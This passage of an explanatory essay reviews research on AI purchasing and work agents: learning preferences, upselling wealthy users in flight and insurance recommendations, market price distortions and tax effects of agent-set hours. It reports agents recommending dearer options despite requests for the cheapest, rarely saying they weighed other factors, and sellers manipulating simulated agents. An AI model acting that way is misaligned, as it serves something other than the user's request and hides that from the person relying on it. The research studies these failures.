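Past choices were most useful for people whose preferences did not fit standard theory. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80 percent chance of $40, but also prefers a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the theory predicts that the preference will not change. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal lowered accuracy by 4.1 points for the agent with written instructions and by 2.6 points for the agent with past choices. For people with no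 reversals, the two agents did about equally well.

The agent based on past choices did better for 46 percent of people, the agent based on written instructions did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Most participants were bad at telling which agent was better for them. Among those for whom the choice mattered, 56 percent picked the better agent, which is not significantly different from chance. Those who picked the agent based on written instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the agent based on past choices were right on average that it was better, but greatly overestimated the difference.

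People may also misjudge how much to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation experiment with 243 people, 44 percent preferred an AI adviser and 19 percent preferred an agent that would act for them. Yet access to the agent was the only option that increased the group's total gain.

When Ellis and Huang repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the two models handled conflicting evidence differently. Some agents received both a person's instructions and their past choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49 percent of the time. A user could therefore give the same information to agents built on different models and get different purchases.

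The experiment favoured past choices as a guide to what people want, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A traveller who had taken only short domestic flights would have no record of choices about long layovers, but could tell an agent in one sentence to avoid them.

### Recommending dearer options to richer users

More information about a user can also make an agent less faithful to the user's request. Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (*Et Tu, Brute?*, 2026) ran about 325,000 trials in which agents recommended flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes in computer science. They used 13 models and a fixed list of 200 options for each type of purchase, such as 200 flights from Denver to Chicago costing between $91 and $883.

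The 32 fictional users were all named Alex and covered every combination of five factors with two possible values each: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each made the same kinds of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", so any difference in the recommendations came from what the agent learned about them. The agents were supposed to act in the user's interest, and nobody told them to consider wealth. Each agent recommended five options, and the researchers compared their average price for wealthy users and for users with money troubles. The table shows the price difference for some of the models when the agent could look up the user's full profile.

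| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid answers |
| Qwen3.5-35B | $141 | $133 | $3,827 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users for every type of purchase with enough valid answers. On average, the flights that agents recommended cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for users with money troubles than for users they knew nothing about. For insurance, the differences were $172 and $14. Priyanshu and colleagues interpret this as upselling to the rich rather than adjusting equally for rich and poor. But if agents already recommend fairly cheap options to users they know nothing about, they have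 little room to go lower for poorer users.

Removing the profile did not solve the problem, because agents could work out a user's wealth from emails about other matters. With access to the full inbox, the average gap for flights was about a third as large as with the profile. Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $59 with the full inbox but $248 when it could open only two emails. Priyanshu and colleagues suspect that an agent limited to two emails opens the financial ones first and reads nothing else that would weaken their influence.

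Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the flight gaps to about $20 or less for capable models. Blocking other parts generally did not reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them. With users' employment blocked, GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month.

### A wrong objective or a wrong inference

These gaps do not prove that the agents served anyone badly. Wealthy travellers may well prefer a direct flight in a better seat, in which case recommending one is good service. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, a theoretical paper about agents and taxation, separate the possibilities with a simple formula. The agent ranks options by

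Û + b

where Û is the agent's estimate of what the user wants, and b is anything else that influences the ranking, such as a platform's wish for more revenue. A wrong inference is an error in Û, which better information about the user can correct. A wrong objective means that b is not zero, and better information about the user will not correct that.

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, though wealth should be irrelevant to that request. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else. Recommending a more expensive flight clearly fails to follow the request, but it could still come from a wrong inference. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that a model may take "cheapest" to mean cheap for someone with that much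 money.

Setting a maximum price brought the gap close to zero for most capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a useful precaution for anyone using such an agent, but the result is weak evidence about what caused the gap. The maximum excluded three quarters of the options, so even an agent that favored higher spending would have had little room to steer users toward it.

A better test would offer two identical tickets at different prices. No belief about a traveller's tastes could justify recommending the more expensive one, so an agent that did so more often for wealthy users would probably have a wrong objective. Researchers could also ask the agent to predict what a real user would choose, then compare its prediction and its recommendation with the user's own choice. Suppose the agent recommends a $300 flight to someone who would have chosen one for $150. If it predicted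 the $300 flight, it misjudged the user. If it predicted the $150 flight, something other than the user's preferences is affecting its recommendation. The experiment could not distinguish these cases because its users were fictional and made no choices of their own.

### When prices stop reflecting preferences

Hadfield and Koh consider, in theory, what happens to a whole market if many people buy through imperfect agents. An agent's mistakes may leave its user with less suitable goods, just as the user's own mistakes would. They can also change prices so that they no longer reflect what people want. Hadfield and Koh conclude that prices remain accurate if the market is large enough that no single buyer affects the price much, and agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

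Suppose 200 travellers each want one of 100 seats, and the most that each would pay runs evenly from $1 to $200. The seats sell out at a price of about $100. If each agent is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its traveller's limit by $20, the price stays at about $100, but around ten travellers who value a seat at less than $100 get one in place of ten who value it more. This loses about $200, or a little over 1 percent, of the $15,000 that the seats would be worth to the 100 travellers who value them most.

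If every agent overestimates by $20 instead, the right travellers still get the seats, but the price rises to $120 and they pay $2,000 more in total. An airline would also conclude that it was worth spending up to $120 to add another seat, when the next traveller would pay only about $100 for it.

Errors in the agents' estimates can average out to zero and still move the price. Suppose 60 of the 200 travellers would pay $150 and the other 140 would pay $90, so the 100 seats sell for $90. If half the agents in each group overestimate by $20 and half underestimate by $20, 130 agents will pay at least $110, and the price will rise to $110. Hadfield and Koh's condition therefore has to hold for what the agents buy at each price, not just for their estimates of what people want.

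There is some evidence that agents do not behave independently of one another. Priyanshu and colleagues found that GPT, Gemini and Qwen models gave similarly priced recommendations to the same users, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.95. The models may agree partly because they judge the users correctly, but they would also share any mistakes in that judgement. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation of a market where AI agents represent both customers and businesses, gives clearer evidence of a common bias. When choosing between restaurants or contractors, agents built on every model tested tended to favour the first proposal they received. If real agents do the same, a business could win customers by replying faster instead of by charging less or doing better work. Sellers could also manipulate the simulated agents, which is another way many agents could make the same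 mistake at once.

Agents' mistakes sometimes help consumers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which distorted purchases lead sellers to lower their prices, and consumers can gain more from this than they lose from getting the wrong goods. They also describe a less encouraging model by the economist Annie Liang, in which AI "clones" search for partners on people's behalf. If compatibility depends on enough qualities, a person does better by meeting two people than by having a slightly inaccurate clone search an unlimited number.

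### What income reveals when agents choose the work

Tax policy relies on a similar link between choices and preferences. A worker who chooses their own hours and keeps $20 for the last hour each week will stop at about the point where another hour of free time is worth $20 to them. If a small tax rise leads them to work one hour less, they lose $20 of pay but gain free time worth about the same, so the rise does them almost no harm beyond the tax itself. The Saez formula discussed earlier depends on this reasoning.

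Zhang and colleagues ask what happens if an agent sets the hours instead, for example by choosing shifts on a delivery platform. If the agent makes the person work too much, they might value the free time lost to the last hour at $26, and working an hour less would make them $6 better off. If it finds them too little work, they might value that free time at only $15, and working an hour less would leave them $5 worse off. The government could see the same income and the same response to the tax in all three cases. Zhang and colleagues call such income "welfare-opaque" and prove that the usual tax statistics can be identical while the effects on welfare differ. Their correction to the standard formula raises tax rates where agents make people work too much and lowers them where agents make people work too little. To use it, a government would need to know at least roughly how far agents' choices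 depart from what workers want.

The researchers also tested five AI models as agents for fictional workers, in 4,500 runs with different incomes, taxes and instructions. The models chose between work schedules that listed weekly hours, after-tax income, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. When told to act faithfully for the worker, they picked the schedule with the highest score essentially every time. When given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly still picked the highest-scoring schedule, GLM mostly switched to lower-earning schedules, and GPT-mini mostly switched to higher-earning ones. Qwen switched in both directions. Nobody has yet measured such effects on real workers' incomes.

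The near-perfect results for faithful agents also depended on giving the models the score itself. When the models had only a formula for calculating it, their rankings matched the intended ones much less well. When they had only the hours, income, needs and fatigue, their rankings hardly matched at all.
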